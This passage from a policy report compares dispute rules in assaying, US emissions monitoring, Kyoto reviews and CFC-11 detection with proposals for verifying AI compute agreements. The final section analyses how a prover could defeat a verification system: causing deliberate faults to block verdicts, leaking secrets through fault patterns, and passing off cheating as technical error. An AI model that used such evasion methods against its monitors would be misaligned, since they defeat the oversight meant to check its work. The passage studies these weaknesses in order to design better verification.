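A single limit was too strict for one mine and too loose for the other. The formula also assumes that neither laboratory is biased, which Murray considers unrealistic. Asahi won 80% of the umpired disputes over the gold high in arsenic and lead, and 86% of those over the other gold. Murray, who speaks for Asahi, attributes this to the refiner's greater resources and specialization. If that explanation is right, the side that can afford the better laboratory will tend to win even when the umpire is impartial.

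### What the method requires

All three laboratories test parts of the same sample, so if that sample does not represent the whole shipment, their results may agree closely and still be wrong. The reserved part must also stay usable until the dispute ends. Some chemical agents break down in storage, so the OPCW asked its scientific advisers how to store samples for long periods. Timperley and Forman list the substances these agents break down into. In metal refining, the reserve may be the only material left to test. Umicore warns customers that it cannot retest a settled shipment because it will already have refined the metal.

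Both sides also need to accept the third laboratory, preferably before they know whom its result will favor. Umicore names three approved umpires in its terms. A contract for lead from the Cerro Los Gatos mine, also reproduced by Law Insider, rotates the work among several laboratories and requires the parties to try to settle before turning to one.

Committed records of an AI computation, whether from the prover's logs or from network monitors, suit this method well because anyone can copy them exactly and a referee can repeat a disputed step. The main difficulty is finding a third party that both states would trust with the contents. A past power reading does not suit the method, because every copy of the log contains the same meter error. To check the reading, the parties would have needed a second meter running at the time.

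## Emissions rules that correct or replace a doubtful figure

US regulators cannot retest smoke after it leaves a chimney, so they require power plants to compare their pollution monitors with a second instrument at set intervals. Plants must also correct later readings from a monitor that reads low and fill missing hours with *default values*, which a rule fixes in advance. Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, could replace a government's estimate of its emissions with a deliberately cautious one.

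The American rules, known as Part 75, grew out of a 1990 law against acid rain. A power plant needs one *allowance* for each ton of sulfur dioxide it emits, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a limited number. Monitors in the chimney measure the gas's concentration and the flow rate, which together give the tons emitted. The owner is the prover and the EPA is the verifier. EPA's *Overview* (2015), a chapter of a guide for plant operators, explains that errors matter to both. The owner uses up extra allowances, which have a market price, if a monitor reads high, and the plant can emit more than its allowances cover if the monitor reads low.

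### The relative accuracy test audit

In a *relative accuracy test audit*, a testing team measures the gas with a reference method while the plant's monitor is running. It may bubble the gas through a solution and analyze that in a laboratory, or use separately calibrated instruments. The team needs at least nine pairs of readings. It then calculates

relative accuracy = (|d| + c) / R,

where d is the average difference between the reference method and the monitor, and R is the average reference reading. The *confidence coefficient* c allows for the small number of runs. It is

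c = t × S / √n,

where S is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs, and t is a multiplier from statistical tables (2.306 for nine runs).

J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), a compliance publisher's copy of the technical rules, gives a limit of 10% for monitors of sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and gas flow. The EPA's 1990s guide still gives 15% for flow.

This test alone would let a precise but biased monitor pass. In the EPA guide's example, a monitor that always reads 9% low would understate the plant's emissions indefinitely. Part 75 therefore adds a *bias test*, which a monitor fails if its average reading is below the reference average by more than c. A monitor with no bias has at most a 2.5% chance of failing.

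Suppose the reference method averages 500 parts per million (ppm) over nine runs and a monitor averages 480. The table compares two monitors with this 20 ppm shortfall but different amounts of scatter.

| | Precise monitor | Noisy monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the differences | 12 ppm | 30 ppm |
| Confidence coefficient | 9.2 ppm | 23.1 ppm |
| Relative accuracy | 5.8% (passes) | 8.6% (passes) |
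| Bias test | Fails, since 20 > 9.2 | Passes, since 20 < 23.1 |
| Correction to later readings | × 1.042 | None |

The owner of the precise monitor can find and fix the cause of the bias, which the EPA prefers, or multiply all later readings by a *bias adjustment factor*,

1 + d / M,

where M is the monitor's average during the test. Here it is 1 + 20/480, or 1.042. If the plant really emits 10,000 tons a year, the monitor shows 9,600, and the correction brings this back to about 10,000. Without it, the owner would save 400 allowances a year.

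The noisy monitor has the same shortfall but is not corrected, because its scatter makes the bias harder to prove. The accuracy limit keeps this loophole small. To pass both tests, a monitor's shortfall must be no larger than c, and the shortfall plus c must be no more than 10% of the reference average, so the measured shortfall can be at most 5% of that average.

The testing team can also make more than nine runs and discard up to three, as long as at least nine remain and it reports the discarded ones. This protects the owner against a spoiled run but leaves some room to choose the runs with the best results.

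### A correction in one direction

The bias test detects only monitors that read low. If a monitor reads 4% high, its owner would need about 400 extra allowances for the same 10,000 tons, and the EPA leaves the owner to find and fix the error. This saves regulators work, because the owner has an incentive to look for such errors. It also means the combined total for all plants will tend to be slightly too high.

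The correction applies only from the hour after the audit ends. According to J. J. Keller, plants repeat the audit every six or twelve months. If the monitor in the example had been reading 4% low for six months before the audit, the owner would keep the 200 allowances it had saved. A retroactive correction would recover them, but nobody could tell when the bias began.

The rules are looser for plants with very low emissions. If the reference average is 250 ppm or less, a monitor can pass the accuracy test by coming within 15 ppm of it. At 100 ppm, that permits an error of 15%. If such a monitor fails the bias test, its owner can use a standard correction factor of 1.111 instead of calculating one. For a monitor that reads 86 ppm when the reference is 100, the calculated factor would be 1.163, so the standard one leaves the corrected figure more than 4% too low.

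According to the EPA's guide, the adjustment is typically 3–4% when owners do not fix a detected bias at its source. This suggests that the errors were modest compared with the uncertainties in AI compute accounting, but the figure covers only monitors that failed the test, and the guide does not give the share that failed. The figure also excludes any bias in the reference method, which the audit would pass on to every monitor it corrected.

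### Filling in missing hours

When a monitor breaks down or fails a calibration check, the plant has no valid reading to report. The value it reports instead depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's *availability*. Availability is the share of the plant's operating hours with valid data, as described in eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*. The plant has to calculate availability over roughly the past year of operation.

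For sulfur dioxide, eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets out the replacement values in force in August 2026. The plant fills a short gap with the average of the hours just before and after it. A gap counts as short if it lasts up to 24 hours when the monitor's availability is at least 95%, or up to eight hours when availability is between 90% and 95%. The replacement values are higher for longer gaps and less reliable monitors.

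The next table applies these rules to a 30-hour gap at a hypothetical plant that normally emits one ton an hour at 500 ppm. Its true emissions during the gap are 30 tons.

| Availability | Replacement value | Concentration | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 600 ppm | 36 tons |
| 90% to below 95% | 95th percentile of the same hours | 650 ppm | 39 tons |
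| 80% to below 90% | Highest of the same hours | 800 ppm | 48 tons |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | 2,000 ppm | 120 tons |

On the first two lines, the plant has to use the average of the hours before and after the gap if that is higher. The owner usually calculates the last value from the sulfur content of the dirtiest fuel the plant burns.

An owner with a reliable monitor pays for six extra tons, while one whose monitor has been out of order for more than a fifth of the time pays for 90. Every later missing hour also gets the highest value until the monitor's availability recovers. This gives the owner a financial reason to repair the monitor quickly, without the EPA having to prove that anyone was careless. The owner can also install a certified backup monitor, whose data count as if they came from the main one, according to the eCFR.

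A similar rule covers readings above a monitor's range. If the gas flow exceeds that range, the plant generally has to report twice the top of the range, so an owner gains nothing by setting the range too low.

The mild treatment of short gaps could invite abuse. An owner could switch off the monitor for 20 hours while the plant's pollution controls were out of service, then report the average of the clean hours on either side. A plant that runs all year can lose 438 hours of monitoring before the monitor's availability drops below 95%. However, a plant with such controls can normally use the standard replacement values only if it documents that the controls were working, according to J. J. Keller's *Units with add-on emission controls*.

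The same records can help an honest owner whose monitor has been unreliable. If the records show that the controls worked throughout the gap, the owner can replace the third value in the table with the highest concentration recorded while the controls were operating. Below 80% availability, the rules offer a similar but less generous concession.

### Adjusting a country's figures

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries in 2008–2012, relative to a base year that was usually 1990. Governments mostly calculated their emissions instead of measuring them, by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as burning fuel, by an *emission factor*, the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. Other governments could therefore dispute the method and the inputs without comparing the result with measurements of the atmosphere.

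Teams of experts reviewed each country's emissions inventory every year. A decision published by the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, allowed them to replace an estimate only if it was incomplete, it did not follow the agreed methods, or the government had not explained it well enough for them to check.

The government first had a chance to correct the problem:

1. Within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, the team sent the government a list of problems.
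2. The government had six weeks to reply and, if asked, to revise its estimates.
3. The team had eight weeks to calculate an adjustment for anything still unresolved.
4. The government had four weeks to accept or reject the adjustment.

If the country rejected the adjustment, the dispute went to the treaty's Compliance Committee, whose enforcement branch had 12 weeks to decide. The whole process could take more than a year, which was acceptable for settling a five-year account but would be far too slow to stop a violation in progress.

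To calculate an adjustment, the team normally applied the simplest standard method to whatever data from the country was not in doubt. Otherwise, it could extrapolate from earlier years or use averages from similar countries. It then multiplied the result by a *conservativeness factor*, which grew with the uncertainty of the estimate.

| Uncertainty of the estimate | Factor for 2008–2012 emissions | Factor for base-year emissions |
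|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The base-year factors are below one because a lower base year gave the country a stricter limit. The UNFCCC took the other factors from the 75th percentile of the likely range, assuming that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. They match the formula

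factor = (1 + u)^0.344,

where u is a representative uncertainty for each line of the table (7%, 20%, 40%, 75% and 150%). The exponent is 0.674/1.96, the number of standard deviations to the 75th percentile divided by the number to the edge of a 95% range. For an uncertainty of 150%, this gives 2.5^0.344, or 1.37.

These factors are fairly mild. If the team's estimate was unbiased, true emissions still had a one-in-four chance of exceeding the adjusted figure. Requiring 97.5% confidence would have raised the largest factor from 1.37 to 2.5.

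Adjustments could only work against the country. Suppose a government reported 100,000 tons from a source with an uncertainty above 100%, and the reviewers' method gave 120,000. The reviewers would multiply their estimate by the standard factor for that uncertainty, 1.37, to get an adjusted figure of 164,400. If their method gave 70,000, the same factor would raise it only to 95,900, so the government's higher figure would stand. A review team could depart from the standard factor if it judged the result far too high, but it had to justify this in its report.

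The government could also replace an adjusted figure later with a better estimate, if it submitted the estimate by the time it submitted its inventory for 2012 and the reviewers accepted it. But adjustments to the base year became final once the country's limit had been set, because reopening them would have changed the limit.

### Slovakia's objection, 2012

By March 2013, the enforcement branch had considered only one dispute over an adjustment, according to UNFCCC's *Draft working arrangements relating to the consideration by the enforcement branch* (2013). Zahar describes most of its other early cases as concerning flaws in national institutions that governments soon fixed.

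UNFCCC's *Decision on a Disagreement Whether to Apply Adjustments to Inventories* (2012) describes how the dispute arose. A review team that visited Slovakia in August 2011 recommended 14 adjustments to its figures for 2008 and 2009. Nine concerned road transport, where Slovakia had not explained the values it entered into a computer model. The other five concerned industrial gases used in products such as foam and fire extinguishers. Slovakia had reported that these emissions did not occur, but the reviewers thought some probably did, because they occurred in neighboring countries with similar economies. Together, the adjustments added 396,000 tons, or 0.8%, to Slovakia's total for 2008.

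Slovakia rejected the adjustments and asked for a hearing, which took place in July 2012. The enforcement branch invited two experts to advise it. After Slovakia explained its road transport model, the experts said that nine of the adjustments were no longer necessary. Slovakia then accepted the other five. The branch confirmed both outcomes on 14 July, less than nine weeks after it learned of the dispute.

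The two experts told the branch that Slovakia could have avoided the adjustments by answering the reviewers' questions properly the first time. One of the experts had been a lead reviewer on the team that recommended the adjustments. This could have made the hearing look unfair, but it also meant that someone who knew the original reasoning agreed to drop most of the adjustments. The team could not reconsider its findings because it ceased to exist once it published its report.

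The branch dealt separately with the weaknesses in how Slovakia prepared its inventory. On 17 August, it found that they breached the treaty's rules and gave Slovakia three months to address them, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Non-compliance procedure of Slovakia under the Kyoto Protocol*. Slovakia remained eligible for emissions trading. Because the adjustments had corrected the account without deciding whether Slovakia was at fault, the branch could settle the numbers in July and decide on fault later.

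### The cost to honest parties

A cautious default can count emissions that never happened against an honest party. If lightning destroys a monitor, the plant's owner may have to give up allowances for pollution the plant did not produce. Slovakia nearly had to accept higher figures for its transport emissions because it had explained its calculations badly, although the branch eventually let Slovakia's figures stand.

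A neutral default would be fairer in each case, but it would encourage some parties to lose their data. Suppose one plant emits 40 tons a month, another emits 60, and the default is the average of 50. The dirtier plant can report ten tons less by letting its monitor fail, while the cleaner one keeps measuring, so together they report 90 tons instead of 100. With a default of 60 or more, neither plant gains from a failed monitor. The owner is also better able than the regulator to prevent a failure, since it can maintain the monitor and buy a backup.

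This argument justifies a high default only for failures that the party could have prevented or is likely to exploit. The American rules follow this reasonably well, with mild defaults for occasional failures and much more severe ones for persistent failures. Kyoto's rules relied more on letting the party correct a figure before and after the adjustment. An honest party needs at least one of these protections, because a severe default with no way to correct it would treat a broken instrument almost like a violation.

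The same objection would be more serious under a fixed limit on AI training. If a data center's meter failed, a natural ceiling for the missing figure would be the work its chips could do at full speed. For the 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example, that is 0.085 × 10^25 FLOP a day, so a 12-day gap would use up a limit of 10^25 FLOP. At 43% utilization, the chips would need about 27 days to do that much work. A power plant can buy more allowances to cover an inflated figure, but a government under a fixed limit would appear to have broken it. A backup meter or a default based on past use would make a false violation less likely.

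A default figure also settles only how much was emitted or computed. Sulfur dioxide does the same harm whichever hour it leaves the chimney, so a high enough estimate protects the emissions cap. But if a compute agreement bans certain kinds of training, a prover might willingly accept the highest possible figure for a missing week to hide what its chips were doing.

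## Reported emissions contradicted by the atmosphere

Kyoto reviewers checked governments' calculations against other calculations. For CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, scientists compared governments' reports with measurements of the atmosphere and found that somebody was probably making the gas in secret. No treaty rule required them to make this comparison or obliged any particular government to explain the result.

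Manufacturers had used CFC-11 mostly to make foam. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required countries to end production by 2010, and they had reported almost none since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, so emissions should have fallen slowly as the remaining gas escaped.

### A decline that slowed

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) uses measurements from remote stations run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

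A simple balance turns these figures into emissions:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total amount in the air.

In 2016, the concentration was about 230 ppt. Each ppt corresponds to about 23,000 tonnes of the gas, so the atmosphere held about 5.3 million tonnes. The gas lasts 57.5 years on average, so about 92,000 tonnes broke down that year. But the total fell by only about 23,000 tonnes, so about 69,000 tonnes of new gas must have entered the air. Montzka and colleagues' fuller model gives 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, up from 54,000 for 2002–2012. The increase of 13,000 tonnes a year has a standard uncertainty of 5,000.

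Assuming a lifetime of 65 years would lower the calculated total from 69,000 tonnes to about 59,000. It would also lower the estimates for earlier years by a similar amount, so the increase would hardly change.

A milder mismatch had existed for a decade. Scientists had expected the decline to become 1.5 to 2 times as fast after 2002, as production ended and the gas in the foam ran out, but the rate stayed steady. A wrong assumption about the foam or the gas's lifetime could explain a steady mismatch, but a sudden change after 2012 was harder to explain that way.

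### Old foam, air circulation or new production

Montzka and colleagues considered several explanations. The first was that old foam had started to leak faster, perhaps because people were demolishing the buildings that contained it. For this to explain the measurements, the share of the stored gas escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in the developed countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s, yet US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014.

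Changes in air circulation were a more serious alternative explanation. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. If less CFC-11-depleted air mixes back down, the concentration near the ground falls more slowly even if emissions stay the same. Simulations using observed weather data suggested that such changes could account for up to half the apparent increase in emissions.

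They could not account for all of it. When the simulations kept emissions constant after 2012, the concentration fell faster than it actually did. The simulations also failed to reproduce a 50% rise in the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres. That rise suggested that more gas was entering the air in the north.

Measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii indicated roughly where the emissions came from. In autumn, air from Asia reaches the observatory carrying other industrial gases. Before 2013, CFC-11 levels did not closely follow the levels of those gases, but afterwards they did. The air with the highest levels had passed over eastern Asia.

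Factories can also make CFC-11 by accident when they produce related chemicals, but Montzka and colleagues expected the amounts to be small and most of the gas to be captured. They concluded by elimination that somebody was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it. The estimated increase was only 2.6 standard uncertainties above zero, but the evidence from the two hemispheres and from Hawaii considerably strengthened the conclusion.

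### From concentrations to a region

To find the source, scientists needed stations close enough to detect plumes before they mixed into the background air. Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan were both downwind of eastern China. The scientists then used an *atmospheric inversion*, which works backward from concentrations to the emissions that would have produced them.

A computer model uses weather records to trace the air that reached the station at each measurement, then calculates how much a given emission in each region would have raised the reading. Analysts subtract the background concentration from the readings and look for the regional emissions that best fit the remainder. An invented example with one station and two regions shows the principle.

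| Day | Rise per 1,000 tonnes a year from region A | Rise per 1,000 tonnes a year from region B | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 ppt | 0.1 ppt | 5.2 ppt |
| 2 | 0.1 ppt | 0.4 ppt | 1.8 ppt |

Only emissions of 10,000 tonnes a year from A and 2,000 from B fit both days. Real inversions have many more measurements and regions, and no combination fits every measurement perfectly. Analysts therefore usually start with a prior estimate for each region and adjust it as far as the data justify. If the wind never carries air from a region to any station, the prior estimate for that region stays unchanged.

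Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a standard uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes. The increase came mainly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, as some of the scientists explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

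The regional estimate made it possible to ask one government to explain the global discrepancy. The Hawaiian data had pointed to a large part of a continent, where several governments could have blamed the emissions on their neighbors. The two studies shared some authors, including Montzka and Rigby, but the regional estimate depended on different stations and on short-lived plumes instead of the slow global trend, so changes in the stratosphere could not easily have produced both results.

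Rigby and colleagues attributed at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China. They found no significant increase in other regions with suitable data, but many possible sources had no long-running station nearby, and the rest of the increase could have come from one of them. Eastern China could also account for the entire real increase. If circulation caused half of the apparent global increase, only 6,500 tonnes a year would be left to explain, which is less than eastern China's 7,000.

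### Two kinds of error

A production report and an inversion have different sources of error. A report adds up what factories declare, so it can be accurate to the tonne for those factories and still omit a secret one. A tolerance band based on the accuracy of the factories' weighing scales would not cover that omission. An inversion also detects gas from the secret factory, but with a wide uncertainty that comes from the weather model, the background level and the small number of stations.

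Some of that uncertainty is bias. If the model in the invented example underestimated every rise per 1,000 tonnes by 20%, it would overestimate emissions from both regions by 25%, and more days of data would not correct this. But a doubling of emissions would still appear as a doubling. As long as the bias stays the same, inversions are therefore better at detecting changes in emissions than at establishing their exact level.

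The two methods also measure different quantities, production and emissions. Gas that a factory makes today may stay in foam for decades, and an inversion does not show whether the gas in a plume is new or old. Rigby and colleagues needed further arguments to conclude that the increase probably came from new production. They also could not determine which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. That evidence came from on-the-ground investigations by the Environmental Investigation Agency (a campaign group) and the New York Times, which had reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were still using CFC-11.

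Checking reported emissions against atmospheric measurements resembles compute accounting, except that emissions from every country eventually mix into the same atmosphere, so a few stations can measure the global total without anyone's permission.

### The response to the finding

Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal production sites by the time the 2019 study appeared, according to the University of Bristol. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* attributes a government crackdown to the studies and investigations.

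The Montreal Protocol's members first responded collectively in November 2018, before anyone had published a regional estimate. They asked the treaty's scientific and technical panels to investigate and asked governments for relevant information, but named no country. They later took steps to extend atmospheric measurements to regions with poor coverage.

CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) put the region's 2019 emissions at 5,000 tonnes (standard uncertainty 1,000 tonnes), no higher than before 2013. Science News reported that global emissions also returned to their 2008–2012 average in 2019, and that eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall. Unlocated sources may explain some of the rest.

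Park and colleagues also strengthened the case for new production. After 2013, eastern China had unexpectedly high emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories often make alongside CFC-11. Emissions of both gases fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, as one would expect if factories stopped production first and the remaining CFC-11 escaped later.

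This timing suggests that production fell during 2017 and 2018. Part of the decline may therefore have come before Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018, in which case publication cannot explain all of it. Park and colleagues say only that "timely reporting" and action by Chinese industry and government may have helped avoid a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. The crackdown probably contributed to the decline, but the atmospheric data cannot separate its effect from that of earlier decisions by producers.

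The delay in discovering the problem had lasting effects. By 2019, foam and other products in eastern China may have held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013. If 3.2% of this extra gas escapes each year, the rate Montzka and colleagues used for stored gas worldwide, it would initially add about 3,600 tonnes to annual emissions. Researchers running future inversions will have to account for these leaks, or they could mistake them for another violation.

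### Methane alerts from satellites

Scientists took about six years to publish evidence of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. Some satellites can now locate a large methane leak within days because they can detect individual plumes. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which sends free alerts about such leaks. The alerts originally covered oil and gas sites, but UNEP (2026) announced in June 2026 that it had extended them to coal and waste.

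The International Energy Agency's guidance, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, describes how satellite images lead to alerts. Software scans the images for plumes, and at least two experts check each candidate. Analysts then match the plume to a facility and its likely operator. UNEP usually sends the alert one to seven days after the satellite detects the plume.

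UNEP sends the alert to the government's *focal point*, the person or office the government has named to receive alerts. It encourages the focal point to acknowledge the alert, pass it to the operator and send back what the operator finds. If the government hasn't named a focal point, UNEP sends the alert to the country's representative to UNEP and hopes it reaches someone who can contact the operator. UNEP also alerts the company directly if the company belongs to a UNEP reporting partnership.

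The IEA's suggested timetable depends on the size of the leak and whether the site has leaked before. Leaks above five tonnes an hour always go on the urgent track.

| Step | Urgent | Fast | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government assigns and classifies the alert | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| Government notifies the operator | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| Operator finds the source, fixes it or plans a repair, and reports | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
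| Government checks the response | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Government records the case and informs UNEP | 8 days | 16 days | 24 days |
| Total | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The timetable is not binding unless a government writes it into law. The only automatic consequence is that UNEP publishes data on the leak 30 days after the alert and shows whether it has received feedback.

The IEA warns officials that if an operator inspects the site and finds no leak, this does not prove the satellite wrong, since the leak may have been brief or intermittent. The operator's maintenance records may show what happened at the time. The original images are public, and UNEP keeps monitoring the site, so others can check an operator's claim that it has repaired the leak.

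### Alerts without an answer

Most alerts get no reply. According to Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks*, the response rate rose from 1% to 12% in the year before October 2025. In June 2026, UNEP put the rate at 13%. The system had issued more than 5,000 alerts by then, and only ten countries had reached a response rate of 80%, UNEP's goal for 2030.

A response means that somebody investigated and sent information back, but the leak may not have stopped. Far fewer repairs and other reductions have been confirmed. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reports them at 46 sources in 13 countries by November 2026. Dividing 46 by 5,000 would understate the success rate, because one source can cause many alerts. Some repairs were simple. In Kazakhstan, an operator used soap foam to find a leaking valve and quickly fixed it.

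In countries with a focal point, nearly a third of the sources receive a response, compared with 2% in the 14 countries that have received alerts but have no focal point. The IEA treats the difference as a clear effect of naming a focal point. A known recipient surely helps, but governments that want to deal with their leaks are also more likely to name one, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect.

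### When a discrepancy starts a deadline

A government with no duty to answer a methane alert may stay silent because it is hiding something, because it lacks staff, or because nobody passed the message on, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Kyoto, by contrast, set a six-week deadline, after which reviewers could adjust an unexplained figure without knowing why the government had not answered.

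A deadline must also apply to a specific party. Under the Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure, a government can formally question another's compliance, and the other then has three months to reply, or longer if circumstances require. In 2018, governments had no clear party to question about the global excess of CFC-11. A treaty could instead set two deadlines. The first would start when a discrepancy was found, and the scientific panels would have to locate the source before it passed. The second would start once they had located it, and would apply to the government concerned. The panels could meet the first deadline only if there were enough monitoring stations to locate the source.

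The United States adopted a stricter rule for methane in 2024. When the Environmental Protection Agency forwards an approved third party's report of a very large leak, the operator has five days to begin an investigation and 15 days to report the results. But in October 2026, the agency announced that it would propose rescinding the program, according to Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*. The program may therefore end before anyone learns how many operators would meet the deadlines.

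## What AI verification proposals do when checks disagree

The American methane rule specified who had to respond to an alert and how soon. Proposals for verifying AI agreements are generally more detailed about how to raise an alarm than about what should happen next. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (working paper, June 2026) has one of the fullest designs for the alarm. Two rival states could add the equipment in this design to existing data centers without having to trust each other's chips.

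### Computers that each side trusts

Devices called *network taps* copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers, hash it, and send the verifier only the hashes. The prover keeps the traffic or the means to reproduce it. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must enter the matching records into an isolated set of computers inside its own data center.

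There are at least three of these computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the third. They come from different suppliers and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Each does the same work:

1. It hashes the record and compares the result with the hash from the tap.
2. It re-runs the declared computation and checks that the output matches exactly.
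3. It screens the work for violations, such as the use of a model that the parties have not approved.

The computers then compare their verdicts. If they match, both parties receive the verdict at the same time. When there is no problem, the verdict can consist of only the hashes of the records checked.

The trusted computers can be simple, because each can send the inputs for heavy computation to an ordinary AI chip that nobody trusts. The trusted computer withholds the output that the prover declared, so a corrupted chip can't copy it. Using simple trusted computers makes it more realistic to find a third party, since few countries could supply an advanced AI chip of their own.

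### What each failure implies

A check can fail in three ways, which Cankaya treats differently.

| Failure | Possible causes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The record is missing or does not match its hash | The prover lost, altered or withheld it | The prover has failed the check |
| The re-run does not reproduce the output | False settings in the log, a technical fault, or different work from that declared | Investigation |
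| The computers reach different verdicts | A faulty or corrupted computer | No verdict leaves, and an investigation begins |

The first rule is strict because the prover is responsible for keeping the record. If missing records were excused, the prover could delete incriminating ones and claim they were lost. The prover can also check each hash against its own copy of the traffic when the tap sends the hash, so it can report a faulty tap before anyone samples the record.

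An honest prover can still lose data. If it loses one record in a million and the verifier checks 1,000 a day, it will fail a check about once every three years. Keeping a second copy on separate disks would make this much rarer.

A re-run that gives the wrong output is weaker evidence about the prover because, as with the exact replays described earlier, one wrong software version in the log could cause it.

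When the prover's and verifier's computers disagree, the system blocks the verdict because each computer has handled the prover's secrets. The verifier's computer could hide part of the prover's model in a false report. Releasing only identical verdicts prevents that leak unless the prover's computer produces the same report. The rule also protects the verifier, because the prover's computer cannot certify banned work as compliant on its own.

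A majority vote would be weaker than unanimity because the verifier and the third party could outvote the prover and release its secrets, or the prover and the third party could outvote the verifier and hide a violation. But unanimity lets a prover whose work is about to fail the screening block the verdict by making its own computer disagree, a problem Cankaya does not discuss at length. The verifier then learns only that the computers disagreed, so blocking the verdict is safe only if disagreements themselves have consequences.

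### A budget for faults

A fault can also leak information. Cankaya notes that a computer can reveal one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, because the verifier sees that the check produced no verdict. For example, if the verifier's computer spoils a check only when the prover's model has a certain design, the verifier can learn about the design from the missing verdict.

Repeated faults can carry longer messages, especially if the verifier can tell which check failed. With 1,000 checks a day and one fault allowed, there are 1,001 possible outcomes, enough to convey about ten bits. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 26 days. Ten faults a day could convey about 78 bits. A single combined verdict for each day would reduce the leak to one bit a day, but one fault would delay the whole day's results.

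Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on a "budgeted rate for such faults, beyond which suspicion is raised". The working paper gives no figure and lists the acceptable amount of leakage as an open question.

The budget has to be larger than the number of faults honest equipment produces. If one check in 10,000 fails for technical reasons, a verifier that makes 1,000 checks a day will see about 37 faults a year, give or take six. Honest parties would rarely exceed a budget of 55, but it would leave room for somebody to cause about 18 faults a year on purpose.

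A prover could use those 18 faults to block findings against itself. If one record in a thousand involved banned work, the verifier would sample about one such record a day, so the prover would use them up in under three weeks. The budget is much less effective against a prover that cheats only a few times a year. Separate budgets for each computer would help, since a computer that often disagrees with the other two is the natural one to suspect.

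### The attribution problem

A mismatch alone does not identify its cause. Cankaya calls this the *attribution problem*. The cause may be a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in a chip's memory, screening software that misclassified a borderline case, or a prover that is cheating.

The prover that Cankaya has in mind, which cheats only when it expects to get away with it, holds back if the chance of detection, multiplied by the cost of getting caught, is more than it expects to gain. But detection costs the prover little if it can blame the mismatch on a malfunction. Deterrence therefore requires

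d × a × L > G,

where d is the chance of detecting a violation, a is the chance that investigators attribute it to cheating, L is the cost of being blamed and G is the gain from cheating. Suppose L is three times G, so that cheating does not pay if d × a is above one third. With a detection probability of 95%, the prover is well deterred if investigators always identify the cause. If they accept a technical excuse for four out of five real violations, d × a falls to 19% and cheating pays.

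Treating every mismatch as cheating would be no better. The verifier in the earlier example would accuse an honest prover 37 times a year, and Cankaya expects an agreement run this way to "quickly collapse under false positives". The working paper cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

Cankaya proposes testing the system before deployment so that both sides know its usual false alarms. Cankaya also proposes agreeing on a procedure with "escalating levels of disclosure and investigation" that "robustly terminates in attribution to either technical error, or malice". But the working paper does not supply this procedure. Cankaya calls the meaning of an investigation "a partly political question", leaves it out of scope, and asks readers what AI verification could borrow from nuclear, chemical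 and biological cases.

Investigators could look for patterns in the mismatches. Cosmic rays should affect all records equally, so if the mismatches mostly involve one model or one time of night, something else is causing them. A bad chip would also produce a cluster, but those mismatches should stop when the work moves to another chip.

Probably no procedure could always end in one of Cankaya's two answers. Scientists never agreed on the cause of the 1979 flash, and the IAEA never got the access it needed to explain North Korea's plutonium. An AI agreement would need a third possible finding, that the cause is unknown, with consequences the parties have agreed on in advance.

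### Testing the suspect equipment

Once the parties suspect a device, they have to agree on who examines it. If either the prover or the verifier tests it first, the other may suspect that side of altering it. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a jointly controlled facility where both sides can inspect hardware at the same time. They intend it mainly for approving equipment, but it would suit a disputed device equally well.

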